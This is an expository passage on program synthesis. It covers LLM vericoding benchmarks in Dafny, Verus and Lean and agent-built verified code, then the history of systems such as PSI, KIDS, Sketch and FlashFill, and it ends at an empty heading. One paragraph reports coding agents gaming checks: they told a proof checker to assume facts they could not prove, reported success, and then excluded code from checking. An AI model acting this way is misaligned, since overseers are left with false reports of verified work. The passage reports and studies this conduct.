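A proof checker can check a proof regardless of where it came from, so a language model can guess at a program and its proof, and the checker will reject wrong guesses. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They coined "vericoding" for producing a program and a checked proof from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from an informal description and produces code that may contain errors.

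Their tasks use three languages. Dafny was designed for writing verified programs, and Verus adds proofs to the widely used language Rust. In both, the programmer adds hints to the code, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver does most of the reasoning. Lean is a proof assistant, and its user writes out more of the argument as a series of commands. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in the same three languages, attributes the difficulty of Dafny and Verus mainly to syntax and that of Lean to the search for a proof.

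Bursuc and colleagues gave nine general models each task with the specification fixed and the code and proof left blank. After a failed attempt, the model received the checker's error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The models had no extra training for these tasks.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
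| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Verina tasks solved by at least one model | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |

The figures of 82, 44 and 27 percent combine the successes of all nine models, so a user with one model should expect the lower numbers in the third row. The Verina row is the fairest comparison of the languages. Verina is a set of 189 tasks written for Lean in 2025, and Bursuc and colleagues translated most of them into Dafny and Verus. CLEVER, another Lean set from 2025, was harder still, and the nine models together solved 8.1 percent of its 161 tasks. Originally, both sets also require the model to write the formal specification from a description, but this experiment left that step out.

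Bursuc and colleagues suggested that Lean scored low because models had mostly learned it from mathematics rather than from code. Verus is at a disadvantage because it is new, and its proofs must also account for the limited size of machine integers, which also made EvalOctal hard to specify. Adding English descriptions to the Verina tasks did not help.

The models improved quickly at writing the proof. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lack only their proof hints, Claude 3 Opus had the best result in June 2024, at 68 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89 percent the following year. The benchmark's summary gives the rise as 68 to 96 percent, but the 96 percent figure again combines several models.

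*P³* (2026) reports that current systems often settle on a program first and only then look for a proof of it, which is roughly the reverse of deductive synthesis. It proposes planning the two together, as Manna and Waldinger's derivations did automatically. General models now do the search that the provers of the 1970s could not manage, while the checkers and solvers come from decades of specialized research in logic. The results therefore support using general pretraining to find proofs, but not to replace the tools that check them.

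Whole software projects are harder than single functions, because a proof in one file may depend on facts about another. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, assembled 43 Lean projects from real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Agents had 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The next best, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed eight. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, either in this test or in an easier version that supplied the code.

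Ye and colleagues found that agents had rarely come close to proving the specifications they failed on. These specifications tended to depend on a few general facts that the agent had never worked out, whereas in nearly all the successful runs the agent had proved smaller theorems and reused them. In five cases where agents could write their own code, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler code was correct but less efficient, like the division program that subtracts one step at a time.

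Proof search has also become far less of an obstacle in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, an AI system that in 2025 proved 78.1 percent of a set of past olympiad problems written as formal statements. Together with a companion system for geometry, it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The organizers of such a contest decide what has to be proved, but the specification of a new program has to be written by someone who may get it wrong.

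### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Recent work on security software suggests that verified code now takes much less human labor. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents build encryption routines and network programs in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proofs. The checker confirmed 49,280 facts about the code, about a tenth of them for a data structure that people had written. For the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, about six hours of supervision replaced an estimated six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp estimated a 20- to 40-fold saving in labor, but this rests on a single comparison.

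The finished code still contained serious errors. A routine in FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. All the proofs succeeded, and only test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In a program for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent built encryption keys from four items and swapped the middle two. The proofs again succeeded, as did the opening exchange with another program, but the first encrypted message failed.

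The proofs for these programs ruled out crashes and illegal uses of memory but did not require the result to match the published standard, so neither error means that the checker was at fault. Philipp did prove that some simpler components, such as the SHA family of fingerprint functions, compute the right result. But someone has to write the formula that defines the right result, and Philipp concluded that checking this formula against the standard was the main job left for people.

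Bursuc and colleagues found similar gaps when they read a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original task, so the models had solved tasks other than the intended ones. Careful human authors make such mistakes too. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their collection by hand, then let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. This method can catch a contradiction, but not a consistent specification that describes the wrong task.

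*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that when a model also writes the specification, an error there can change what the later code is supposed to achieve. A model may therefore do well at writing specifications and at meeting specifications written by others, but still do badly when it has to write a specification and then meet it.

Agents also sometimes get a passing result by changing what is checked. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some facts told the checker to assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded some code from checking. Bursuc and colleagues blocked similar tricks automatically. In the Vero tests, the checks rejected 14 percent of the best agent's remaining specifications as cheating.

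*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a later project that tried to close these gaps. Agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. Once a specification had passed review, the system blocked the agents from editing it. Tools like Verus rely on solvers, but this project accepted a solver's answer only if it came with a certificate that a separately verified program could check. The work uncovered errors in five solvers, including z3, which Verus uses. Philipp acknowledges that a wrong specification could still pass review and be locked in. To catch such mistakes, the project relied on human review and on comparing the specifications with how the solvers behaved.

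## Systems given programming knowledge by hand

The theorem provers of the 1970s searched with general rules of logic that contained little about programming. Human programmers usually rely on methods they already know. To sort a list, for example, they remember a few ways of sorting and pick one. In the mid-1970s, groups at Stanford and MIT tried to write down what programmers know in a form that a machine could apply. Cordell Green, whose prover QA3 had produced a few tiny programs in 1969, led the Stanford group, which built a system called PSI.

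### PECOS and PSI

David Barstow built PECOS, the part of PSI that turned an abstract algorithm into code, and described it in *An Experiment in Knowledge-based Automatic Programming* (1979). An abstract algorithm refers to sets and mappings (a mapping pairs each item with a value) and leaves open how the computer will store them. PECOS contained about four hundred rules on elementary symbolic programming, which deals with names and lists rather than numerical calculation. Each rule recorded something that experienced programmers take for granted, for example that a program can store a set as a linked list, a chain of memory cells in which each cell points to the next. PECOS applied the rules one at a time, each making some part of the algorithm more concrete, until the whole algorithm was written in LISP.

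Suppose an algorithm needs the names common to two sets, A and B, each stored as a linked list of a thousand names. The obvious program looks for each name in A by searching B, which can take a million comparisons. Two other rules lead to a better program. One lets a program represent a set as a mapping that gives "true" for every member and "false" for everything else. The other lets a program store a mapping on the names themselves, because every name in LISP has a property list where programs can attach information. The resulting program marks each name in B, then goes through A and keeps the marked names. That takes about two thousand steps, plus another thousand to erase the marks. Programmers knew this as a clever trick, which Barstow could explain as a combination of ordinary rules.

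The rules also permit the slower program, which works well for sets of two or three names, so PECOS could produce several versions of the same algorithm. Elaine Kant worked on how PSI should use information such as the typical size of a set to choose among them.

The other parts of PSI had to work out the abstract algorithm from a conversation. According to *A Summary of the PSI Program Synthesis System* (Green, 1977), users specified simple programs through a mixture of English, input-output pairs and partial traces, which are records of some of the steps a program should take. PSI consisted of modules that Green called programmed experts, with one person responsible for each. Jerrold Ginsparg, for example, wrote the module that interpreted English. *Building Program Models Incrementally from Informal Descriptions* (McCune, 1979) describes the module that assembled the fragments of a dialogue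 into a complete model of the program, which other modules then coded in LISP. McCune reported that it had built a number of "moderately complex" programs.

That is the builder's own description, and it is hard to tell how much it covers. *Results in Knowledge-Based Program Synthesis* (Green and colleagues, 1979) reviews the whole system and includes an example dialogue. *Research on Knowledge Based Programming*, a project report from the same year, shows that the system was not yet fully integrated. One member of the group worked mainly on fitting new modules together, and the English parser was running on its own. The group planned to use PSI for demonstrations, for studying its strengths and weaknesses, and for four dissertations, and to carry many of its ideas over to a successor called CHI. The dialogue is good evidence that a machine could produce a LISP program from a conversation,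 but not that someone outside the project could have got a program from a different conversation.

Douglas Lenat, also at Stanford, studied the synthesis of longer programs. His experimental system PUP6 relied on structured knowledge about programming and produced programs tens of pages long after several hours of dialogue. Lenat called these dialogues "long, brittle" and warned that many assumptions that seem reasonable for tiny programs become obstacles in large ones.

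### The Programmer's Apprentice

At MIT, Charles Rich, Richard Waters and Howard Shrobe proposed the Programmer's Apprentice in the early 1970s. They gave up full automation and planned a machine that would help a programmer as a junior colleague does. Its knowledge consisted of *clichés*, standard combinations of program parts that programmers recognize and reuse. One example is going through a series of numbers and keeping the positive ones. Each cliché has a fixed skeleton, roles that the programmer fills in, and constraints on what can fill them.

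The same cliché can look different in two programming languages, or in the work of two programmers, so text was a poor way to store it. The group instead developed the Plan Calculus, a notation in which boxes stand for operations and arrows for the flow of data and the order of steps, with logical conditions attached. KBEmacs, a prototype that extended the text editor Emacs, kept a plan alongside the program text. When the programmer changed the text, KBEmacs worked out a new plan, and when the programmer gave a command that changed the plan, it rewrote the text.

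In the main demonstration, a programmer has files of equipment units and repairs and wants a report of the repairs made to one unit. The programmer uses five commands to request a "simple report", go through the chain of repairs belonging to a unit, have the program ask which unit, give the report a title, and remove the summary at the end. From these, KBEmacs produced 55 lines of Ada. The program asks again if the unit does not exist, starts a new page after line 64, and closes its files if something goes wrong. The clichés supplied these details, which were not in the commands. A constraint in the clichés calculated the 64-line limit from a 66-line page and the two lines that each repair takes up.

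But the definition of the simple report cliché is about fifty lines long, nearly as long as the program produced from it. Writing the definition is worthwhile only if many programs reuse the cliché. Rich and Waters thought that a programmer could quickly define a cliché for personal use, but that defining a set for a large group to use over many years was much harder. Programmers also could not easily extend the functions that calculated values such as the page length.

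Another demonstration, the Requirements Apprentice, helped an analyst turn a vague request into a precise one. It began with no information about libraries, but its clichés included a "repository", which holds items and has patrons and staff. The analyst told it that a library is a repository of books, and that an ISBN, the number printed on a book, identifies a book uniquely. The analyst then defined one operation that removes a book from the library and another that removes all books with a particular ISBN. The system reported that the two were identical, since only one book could have a given ISBN. The analyst had confused a title with a physical copy, a mistake already in the published test problem on which the session was based. The system then helped replace "book" with "copy of book" in the statements that needed it.

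The system's objection was useful, and no one had to write code to get it. Its explanation was less useful, because even the shortened list of premises behind the objection had more than twenty entries. Rich and Waters printed the analyst's side of the session as English paraphrases to spare readers the syntax of the input language, so the exchange looks more like a conversation than it was.

Shrobe later looked back on the project in *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)* (Shrobe, Katz and Davis, 2015), which calls the original idea "at least as wildly optimistic as it was visionary". The project had shown that routine software often consists of clichés and that a program could recognize them in existing code, but it had not produced a practical assistant.

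The apprentice was also supposed to record why programmers made their choices. Without the reasons, whoever changes a program years later can easily break it. Programmers seldom write them down, because doing so interrupts their work and mostly helps someone else later. Shrobe and colleagues concluded that recording a reason has to take the programmer less effort than it is worth. An assistant that already knew the standard patterns would ask only about unusual choices, which programmers might enjoy explaining.

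Their 2015 prototype showed how this could work in a small case. When a user designing software for an airborne camera connected the camera to a disk drive, the system reported that the camera produced arrays of pixels while the drive accepted only strings of bytes. The user told it to write the conversion, and it asked whether to go through the image by rows or by columns. The user chose rows and, when the system asked why, explained that rows are stored next to each other, so reading them in order is faster. The system recorded both the choice and the reason. Any experienced programmer would have made this choice without discussion, which suggests that the system needed much more knowledge before its questions would be worth answering.

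### Knowledge of the oil field

After moving to the research laboratory of Schlumberger, a company that surveys oil wells, Barstow came to think his earlier work had concentrated on the wrong knowledge. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Barstow (1984) argued that knowledge of the field in which people will use a program matters at least as much as knowledge of programming.

Schlumberger lowered instruments into boreholes and recorded measurements at each depth. Its programs used these to estimate, for example, how much of the space in the rock held water and how much held oil or gas. Barstow's group read several of the programs, each 50 to 200 pages of FORTRAN. About a quarter of the calculating code applied the central equations, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a result above 100 percent. Experienced interpreters of these measurements had written most of the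 programs after some training in programming. The algorithms were simple, and the difficulty came from how much knowledge about rocks and instruments the programs used.

In one of Barstow's examples, two steps of the solution depend on knowledge that a system with only programming rules would lack. The problem has seven equations in seven unknowns and could be solved directly, but two of the equations are only rough approximations. Someone interpreting the measurements would therefore analyze the solid rock first, using the reliable ones, which leaves four equations in five unknowns. Two of those unknowns are the amounts of quartz and silt. Silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the two reliable instruments respond to both in the same way, and treating them as one material gives four equations in four unknowns.

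Such knowledge also helps a machine choose how to write the code. In one case the group knew that an instrument's readings were reliable only to two digits and that two rounds of a calculation would give four digits of accuracy. The program could therefore do the calculation twice without testing whether the answer had settled.

Barstow's group built a system, φ₀ ("phi-naught"), for colleagues who were developing new equations and needed programs to test them. Users described a rock with icons and menus, in the notation of their field. A rock made of calcite, dolomite and pores gave four equations in six unknowns, and φ₀ could write a program to compute any four of the unknowns from the other two. This took seconds or minutes, compared with the hours or days users typically spent.

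φ₀ never came into widespread use, even though it cut days of work to minutes. Barstow's explanation was that it covered only part of the interpreters' job. It accepted only equations, but interpreters also found it natural to give instructions such as "do this first" or "if the reading is too high, do that", which φ₀ could not express. His account is some of the most informative evidence on hand-coded systems because he was reporting on his own system and its intended users had real work to do.

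He then outlined a larger system, ΦNIX, that would combine knowledge of wells with knowledge of programming at every stage. At the time of the 1984 article, it was an untested proposal.

### KIDS and the transport schedules

In 1981 Green founded the Kestrel Institute, a research organization in California, where Douglas Smith built a system with better practical results. Smith's paper *KIDS* (1990) describes it as semiautomatic. The user writes a formal specification and laws about the operations it mentions, then picks each step of the development from a menu. KIDS carries out the step by logical inference and by applying stored knowledge about how to design and speed up algorithms. Like DEDALUS, it transforms a specification into a program, but a person chooses the steps.

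Smith's example was the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. KIDS contained a general design called global search, which starts with all possible answers, splits them into groups, and discards any group that cannot contain a solution. For the queens, KIDS set up a search that adds one queen at a time. The first version of the program took about an hour to find all 92 solutions. Smith then had KIDS simplify the program and make it keep a running record of quantities it had been recalculating at every step, and the final version took less than a second.

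Smith and Parra (1993), in *Transformational Approach to Transportation Scheduling*, tested KIDS on a practical problem, military transport. They used it to derive programs that assign cargo to ships and aircraft, and ran these programs on plans that US government planners had produced. A typical plan had 10,000 movements. The derived scheduler needed one to three minutes, while the schedulers in service took 36 hours, at least 700 times as long. Another program in service took 2.5 hours just to estimate whether a plan was feasible. Smith and Parra attributed the speed to code that works out the consequences of each decision early. For example, if a shipment must arrive by day 20 and the voyage takes five days, the ship must leave by day 15, which immediately rules out any other cargo that is not ready by then.

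KIDS therefore went beyond short textbook programs and produced software that beat existing tools on a practical problem. The builders made the comparison themselves, though, and they measured the speed of the finished program, not the work needed to produce it. Smith and Parra knew KIDS thoroughly, and they had to express the rules of transport in logic before the system could use them.

### Why the approach stalled

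Rich and Waters estimated in 1992 that fourth-generation languages, which let programmers describe business reports and screens compactly, were in use at perhaps ten thousand sites, and program generators for business software at about a thousand. Most of these tools were ordinary special-purpose programs without a library of rules. Academic research had made a significant commercial difference only in very high-level languages for writing prototypes, such as Refine, which grew out of research at Stanford. These languages were probably in use at no more than a hundred sites.

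One reason was the labor of writing rules. PECOS needed four hundred rules for elementary programs on names and lists. Barstow counted more than a hundred distinct kinds of rock, and cited an estimate that fully describing a rock formation would take over four hundred numbers. That was just one field of application, and new experiments kept changing what researchers knew about it, so someone would also have had to keep revising the rules.

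Adding rules also made it harder to choose among them. Rich and Waters illustrated this with EvalOctal, the function that reads an octal number. They began with one line in SETL that multiplies each digit by its power of 8 and adds up the results. Turning this into the efficient loop of their Pascal version took nine different rules, one of them used three times. Some only rearranged the program so that another rule would fit. At every step many other rules would have fitted too, and some would have done harm. Moving the count of digits out of the loop, normally an improvement, would have blocked the rule that produces the final version. Rich and Waters admitted that the example was misleading because a person had chosen the order, and a machine given only the rules could easily get lost in pointless rearrangements. The builders of such systems ran into much the same search problem that had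 held back theorem provers, and had to ask users for advice or restrict the rules.

Narrow coverage was harder to see from the reports on these systems, because the builders mostly chose the examples. Someone who writes a cliché for simple reports will demonstrate it on a simple report. One such success is enough to show that a machine can do a task, such as turning five commands into a working Ada program. To judge whether an approach scales, a reader would also need to know how it handled requests the builder had not foreseen, how many failed, and how many hours went into writing rules for each new kind of program. People other than its builders did try φ₀, and it covered too little of their work.

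These researchers were nevertheless right about something the theorem provers had left out. Barstow defined an automatic programming system as one that lets a person with no training in computing describe a problem in the terms of their own field, informally and with details missing. This fairly describes how people now ask language models for programs. He asserted that such a system must clearly be specific to one field. That follows if people have to enter each field's knowledge separately, as everyone in this line of work expected. The trade-off that Rich and Waters described rests on the same premise. Lenat took entering knowledge by hand furthest. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge in logical form, and he continued it for decades.

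By 2015, large collections of code were available online, and Shrobe and colleagues thought it plausible that machine learning could find common patterns in them and so supply at least some of the apprentice's knowledge base. They still wanted a library of clichés in a formal notation, and saw learning from code as a less laborious way to build it.

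## Searching for programs from examples and constraints

Researchers spent years writing programming knowledge into machines by hand. Search needs much less of this knowledge, and its main difficulty is the number of programs the machine has to try.

Suppose a language has three basic terms, x, y and 1, and three operators, +, − and ×, each of which joins two expressions. Without operators there are three expressions. One layer of operators adds 27, because each operator can take any of the three terms on its left and any of the three on its right. An expression nested to a depth of at most d is either a basic term or an operator applied to two expressions of depth at most d − 1, so the number of such expressions is

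N(d) = 3 + 3·N(d−1)².

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis and Enumerative Search*, the slides for a 2021 course taught by He Zhu, gives the resulting numbers. The last column below assumes a computer that checks a million expressions a second.

| Greatest depth | Expressions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no noticeable time |
| 1 | 30 | no noticeable time |
| 2 | 2,703 | 3 thousandths of a second |
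| 3 | 21,918,630 | 22 seconds |
| 4 | about 1.4 × 10^15 | about 46 years |

An expression like (x + 1) × (x − y) already has a depth of 2, and useful programs are often deeper. In one exercise from the slides, a program must take the items of a list that come before the first 0, sort them, and put a 0 at the end. In a language with only a few list operations, the answer is `sort(x[0..find(x, 0)]) + [0]`. A search without shortcuts has to look through between three billion and 10^23 programs to find it.

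### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, spent the summer of 1957 at IBM trying to make a computer find its own methods. Turing and Hopper had expected machines to take over only the steps that people could define completely. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958), Friedberg argued for dropping that condition. People could either reduce an activity such as translation to an exact science, he said, or build a machine that could "do things without being told precisely how".

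Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer, Herman, whose programs had 64 instructions. A part named the Teacher ran each program and checked the result, and a part named the Learner kept the scores. Friedberg explained in January 1958 that the machine tried many programs and came to favor, at each of the 64 positions, the instruction that had most often been there when a program succeeded.

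One task was to read two bits and write 1 only if both were 1. On one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of, the machine failed several hundred thousand times before its first success. It solved some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure guessing should have. The newspaper reported that the computer had learned from experience. Friedberg was more careful and said of the machine's success, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about".

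The scoring was at fault. An instruction that copies a bit to some location is useful only if another instruction later reads that location, so scoring each instruction separately gives little information. The machine also received no feedback beyond whether a program had succeeded. Changing one instruction in a failing program nearly always gives another failing program, and the machine had no way to detect whether the change had brought it closer to a working one.

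*A Learning Machine: Part II* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) describes changes that brought the machine's performance to only a little worse than chance. Versions with scoring beat versions without it, which the researchers took as a sign that scoring helped. But the other changes mostly made the search take larger and more random steps, which helps a search that does worse than guessing by making it more like guessing.

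Dividing a problem into parts and solving the easier ones first helped more clearly. Suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing one small task, and the same chance of doing another. Getting both right at once takes about 90 billion attempts, while solving them separately takes about 600,000. The method depends on finding the right parts, which people did in these experiments.

### Summers and recursion from examples

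Phillip Summers's system THESYS, published in 1977, avoided most of the search when building recursive LISP programs from a few examples. It first rewrote each example as a calculation, then looked for a pattern in the calculations (Kitzelmann and Schmid, 2006, *Inductive Synthesis of Functional Programs*).

Suppose the user wants the last item of a list and gives three examples: the list a gives a, the list a, b gives b, and the list a, b, c gives c. LISP has an operation `head`, which returns the first item of a list, and an operation `tail`, which returns everything after it. The letters are all different, so only one combination of these operations produces each answer:

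| Input x | Output | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | `head(x)` |
| a, b | b | `head(tail(x))` |
| a, b, c | c | `head(tail(tail(x)))` |

Each calculation is the one above it with `tail(x)` in place of `x`. The inputs also differ in a regular way, since the first becomes empty after one `tail`, the next after two, and so on. If the pattern continues for longer lists, the program is

`last(x) = if tail(x) is empty then head(x) else last(tail(x))`

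The method assumes that the pattern in the three examples continues, though the examples don't guarantee it. This assumption lets the method generalize from three lists to all lists. The examples therefore all have to be correct and come in order, starting with the simplest input.

The restriction that made the calculations unique also limited what the method could learn. Summers's programs could test whether something was an empty list or a single item, but they could not compare two items. THESYS could learn to reverse a list, which depends only on the items' positions, but not to sort one, which requires comparing them. Its programs also contained only one recursive function. Kitzelmann and Schmid extended the method to learn programs with two. From six examples, their version could learn a program that returns the last item of each list in a list of lists, but it also could not learn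 to sort. They report that interest in this line of work fell in the mid-1980s because the class of programs it could learn had hardly grown.

### Breeding programs

Genetic programming went back to trial and error, with a better way of measuring progress. John Koza of Stanford became its best-known advocate. His *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (2008) describes it as breeding an improving population of programs over many generations, with operations modeled on biology.

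The computer starts with a population of random programs and gives each one a score, its *fitness*, for how well it does on a set of examples. *Selection* picks programs to reproduce, with the better ones picked more often. *Crossover* replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another, and *mutation* changes a piece at random. The new programs form the next generation, and the loop repeats until some program fits all the examples or time runs out.

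Suppose the examples come from the formula x² + x + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7 and 13 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The population contains `(x * x) + 1`, which gives 1, 2, 5 and 10 and is off by 6 in total, and `(x + 1) * 2`, which is off by 8. Crossover can replace the 1 in the first program with `x + 1` from the second. This produces `(x * x) + (x + 1)`, which equals the formula. Few swaps work this well, so the method needs large populations.

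Unlike Friedberg's machine, fitness gives partial credit, so a program that is off by 6 ranks above one that is off by 60. But someone has to choose a measure that rises as programs get closer to the goal, and Gulwani and colleagues say the success of genetic programming depends crucially on that choice. STOKE, a tool that searches for faster machine code by making random changes, needs such a measure too. It counts the wrong bits in a result and also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong place, since moving a value is easier than calculating it.

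By the 2020s, genetic programming could solve short programming exercises. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025), which also tests a language model, reviews earlier results on 25 moderately difficult tasks from programming courses and contests. One task is to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. Researchers had solved 13 of the tasks with a standard form of selection and 17 with a variant that tests programs on a changing sample of the examples.

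Hernandez and colleagues adopted the settings they considered the best available, with 1,000 programs evolving for 1,200 generations, or 1.2 million programs per run. These settings include mutation but not crossover, the operation that most distinguishes breeding from random change.

### Sketch and the search for counterexamples

Programmers often know the outline of a program but find some details hard to work out, such as exactly where a loop should stop. Armando Solar-Lezama's system Sketch, which he and his colleagues presented in 2006, fills in such details. The programmer writes the outline in a language much like C and puts `??` wherever a number is missing. The programmer also states a condition that the finished program must satisfy, or supplies a slow program that gives the right answers.

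A hole can also represent a choice of operation. If a hole h must be between 0 and 4, the programmer can make the program add if h is 0, subtract if h is 1, multiply if h is 2, and so on. A function that makes such choices and calls itself can describe a very large set of expressions in a few lines.

Sketch has to find hole values that work for every input, which is hard to do directly. Checking one finished program is easier, because it only requires looking for an input on which the program fails. General-purpose constraint solvers can do this. They take a set of logical conditions and either find values that satisfy them or establish that none exist. Sketch therefore finds a program that is right on a short list of inputs, then looks for an input on which that program is wrong. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and repeats the process. Researchers call this loop *counterexample-guided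 inductive synthesis*.

Finding the larger of two numbers, x and y, shows how the loop works. The specification is the one from which Manna and Waldinger derived a program by proof. Suppose the candidate programs may use x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction and a choice between two cases, and the search tries simple candidates first.

| Candidate | Input on which it fails | Candidate's answer | Right answer |
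|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

Each failure rules out many programs besides the one that failed. The input (0, 1) eliminates x, 0, x + x and every other program that does not return 1 there. After the first two failures, the constant 1 fits everything on the list, and nobody would have thought to test for it. The fourth failure eliminates every program that uses only addition and subtraction, because any such program equals a·x + b·y + c for some fixed numbers a, b and c. The first three inputs force it to be x + y, which is wrong on the fourth. So the search has to use the conditional, and the solver then confirms that the program found from these four inputs is right for all whole numbers.

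The loop often needs few rounds in practice too. Gulwani and colleagues describe a related method from 2010, by Susmit Jha and others, for small programs that manipulate bits. It has no formula to check programs against and can only obtain the correct output for inputs it chooses. In each round, it looks for an input on which two programs that fit all the results so far give different outputs, then gets the correct output for that input. It narrowed the candidates to a single behavior within 25 rounds.

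Sketch checks programs only on inputs up to a fixed size, so its guarantee is weaker than a proof. In a podcast interview by MIT CSAIL Alliances, recorded after the release of ChatGPT, Solar-Lezama said that users still had to write a fair amount of code and needed skill to judge which parts to leave out. He thought Sketch had not been very effective at making coding easier. He said it had worked better as an engine inside other tools, where someone with many similar problems could use it to build a synthesizer for that kind of problem.

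He also credited Sketch with reviving the field. Before Sketch, he said, researchers paid little attention to program synthesis because they thought it meant generating everything from scratch.

### Throwing candidates away early

The loop still needs a way to propose candidate programs. One approach is to build them up from small pieces and discard any piece that behaves like one already kept. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, calls two pieces observationally equivalent when they give the same outputs on all the example inputs. Two groups published the idea in 2013.

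The terms x, y and 1 and the three operators from the beginning of this section give 30 expressions of depth 0 or 1. On a single example in which x is 2 and y is 3, these expressions have only ten different values: −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The search can keep one expression for each value, which leaves about 300 combinations to try at the next layer instead of 2,700, and the saving grows with every layer. On this example x + 1 and y both equal 3, so the search drops one of them, although they are different programs. This is safe as long as there are no other examples, because replacing one with the other in a larger expression doesn't change the result. A new example may give them different values, and the search then has to take that into account.

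Another way is to start from the outermost operation and work backward from the desired output. Suppose the examples for a program that reverses lists are that [0] gives [0] and [0, 1] gives [1, 0]. The program can't simply apply one function to each item separately, because that function would have to turn 0 into 0 in the first example and 0 into 1 in the second. A search can therefore discard every program of this form without trying any particular function. Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig used rules of this kind in a system they published in 2015.

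Working backward also helps with conditions. If the examples map 1 to 1, 2 to 2, −1 to 1 and −2 to 2, there may be no simple expression that fits them all, but x fits the first two and −x fits the others. The program then needs a test that is true for 1 and 2 and false for −1 and −2, such as x > 0. The two expressions and the test are each much easier to find than the whole program. Friedberg, Dunham and North had saved work in the same way by dividing up problems, but here the examples determine the division.

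### FlashFill

The best-known product of this research is FlashFill. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft published the method in 2011, and Microsoft released it in Excel 2013. Its users are not programmers. Gulwani and colleagues estimated that about a billion people use spreadsheets and that 99 percent of them are not proficient in programming, although Excel has long had a language for automating spreadsheet tasks.

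The idea of using examples came from watching spreadsheet users ask for help in online forums. They often struggled to rearrange text, and they gave experts examples of what they wanted. One example often left the request ambiguous, so user and expert exchanged several rounds of messages, sometimes over days. FlashFill puts a synthesizer in the expert's place. When a user types the desired result for one row and begins on the next, Excel finds a program that fits the example and offers to fill in the rest of the column.

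FlashFill's language is small. A program joins pieces of text end to end, and each piece is either a constant, such as a comma, or a copy of part of the input. The program specifies where a copied part starts and ends by position or by the surrounding text, for instance "where the last word begins". It can also choose between several such recipes to handle different kinds of row, but only once, at the top.

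Even this language contains far too many programs to list. In the earlier example, "John Smith" becomes "Smith, J.", which has nine characters and can be cut into consecutive pieces in 256 ways. If the language has four ways to describe where each copied letter begins and four to describe where it ends, a program can produce the letter "S" in 17 ways, 16 by copying and one as a constant. The same is true of the other letters of "Smith", so there are 17^5, or about 1.4 million, ways to write that one word letter by letter.

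FlashFill stores these programs in a network instead of listing them. The network has ten points, one before each character of the output and one at the end, with a link from each point to every later one. Each link represents the text between its two points and stores all the ways of producing it. Any route from the first point to the last gives a complete program. For each of the five letters in "Smith", the network stores four ways to specify where the letter begins, four for where it ends, and one constant. These 45 entries replace 1.4 million programs. Researchers call such a compact set of all the programs that fit the examples a *version space*.

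When the user gives another example, FlashFill builds a network for it too and keeps only the programs that are in both networks. If "Ada Lovelace" must become "Lovelace, A.", FlashFill discards every program with the constant "Smith".

With only one example, such as "John Smith" becoming "Smith, J.", FlashFill has to rank the programs that remain. It ranks simpler programs higher, partly by counting their pieces. But the program with the fewest pieces is the constant "Smith, J.", which would give every customer in the column the same name, so the ranking also favors copying over constants. The top program then copies the second word, adds a comma and a space, copies the first letter and adds a period. These rules are guesses about what people usually want. "Smith" is both the second and the last word of "John Smith", and no ranking can determine from this example which the user meant. For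 "Mary Ann Evans", copying the second word gives "Ann, M." and copying the last gives "Evans, M."

Some requests are harder to guess. In an example from Gulwani and colleagues, a column of dates in mixed formats contains 2010-24-08, which can only mean 24 August. It also contains 2010-06-07, which the user wants to read in the same day-month order, as 6 July. Someone who sees only 2010-06-07 would probably take it for 7 June.

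A user cannot check ten thousand rows by eye. FlashProg, a related system for extracting data from text files, looks for places where another program that fits the examples would give a different result, and asks the user which result is right. This is Jha's method with the user supplying the answers. It is also close to the dialogue Rich and Waters imagined, although FlashProg can ask only about data in the file.

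FlashFill is better evidence than most earlier systems because strangers use it on tables its builders have never seen, a test that Barstow's φ₀ had failed. Its presence in Excel does not show how often the first guess is right, but a wrong guess does little harm, since the user sees the proposed column and can ignore it.

### The SyGuS contest

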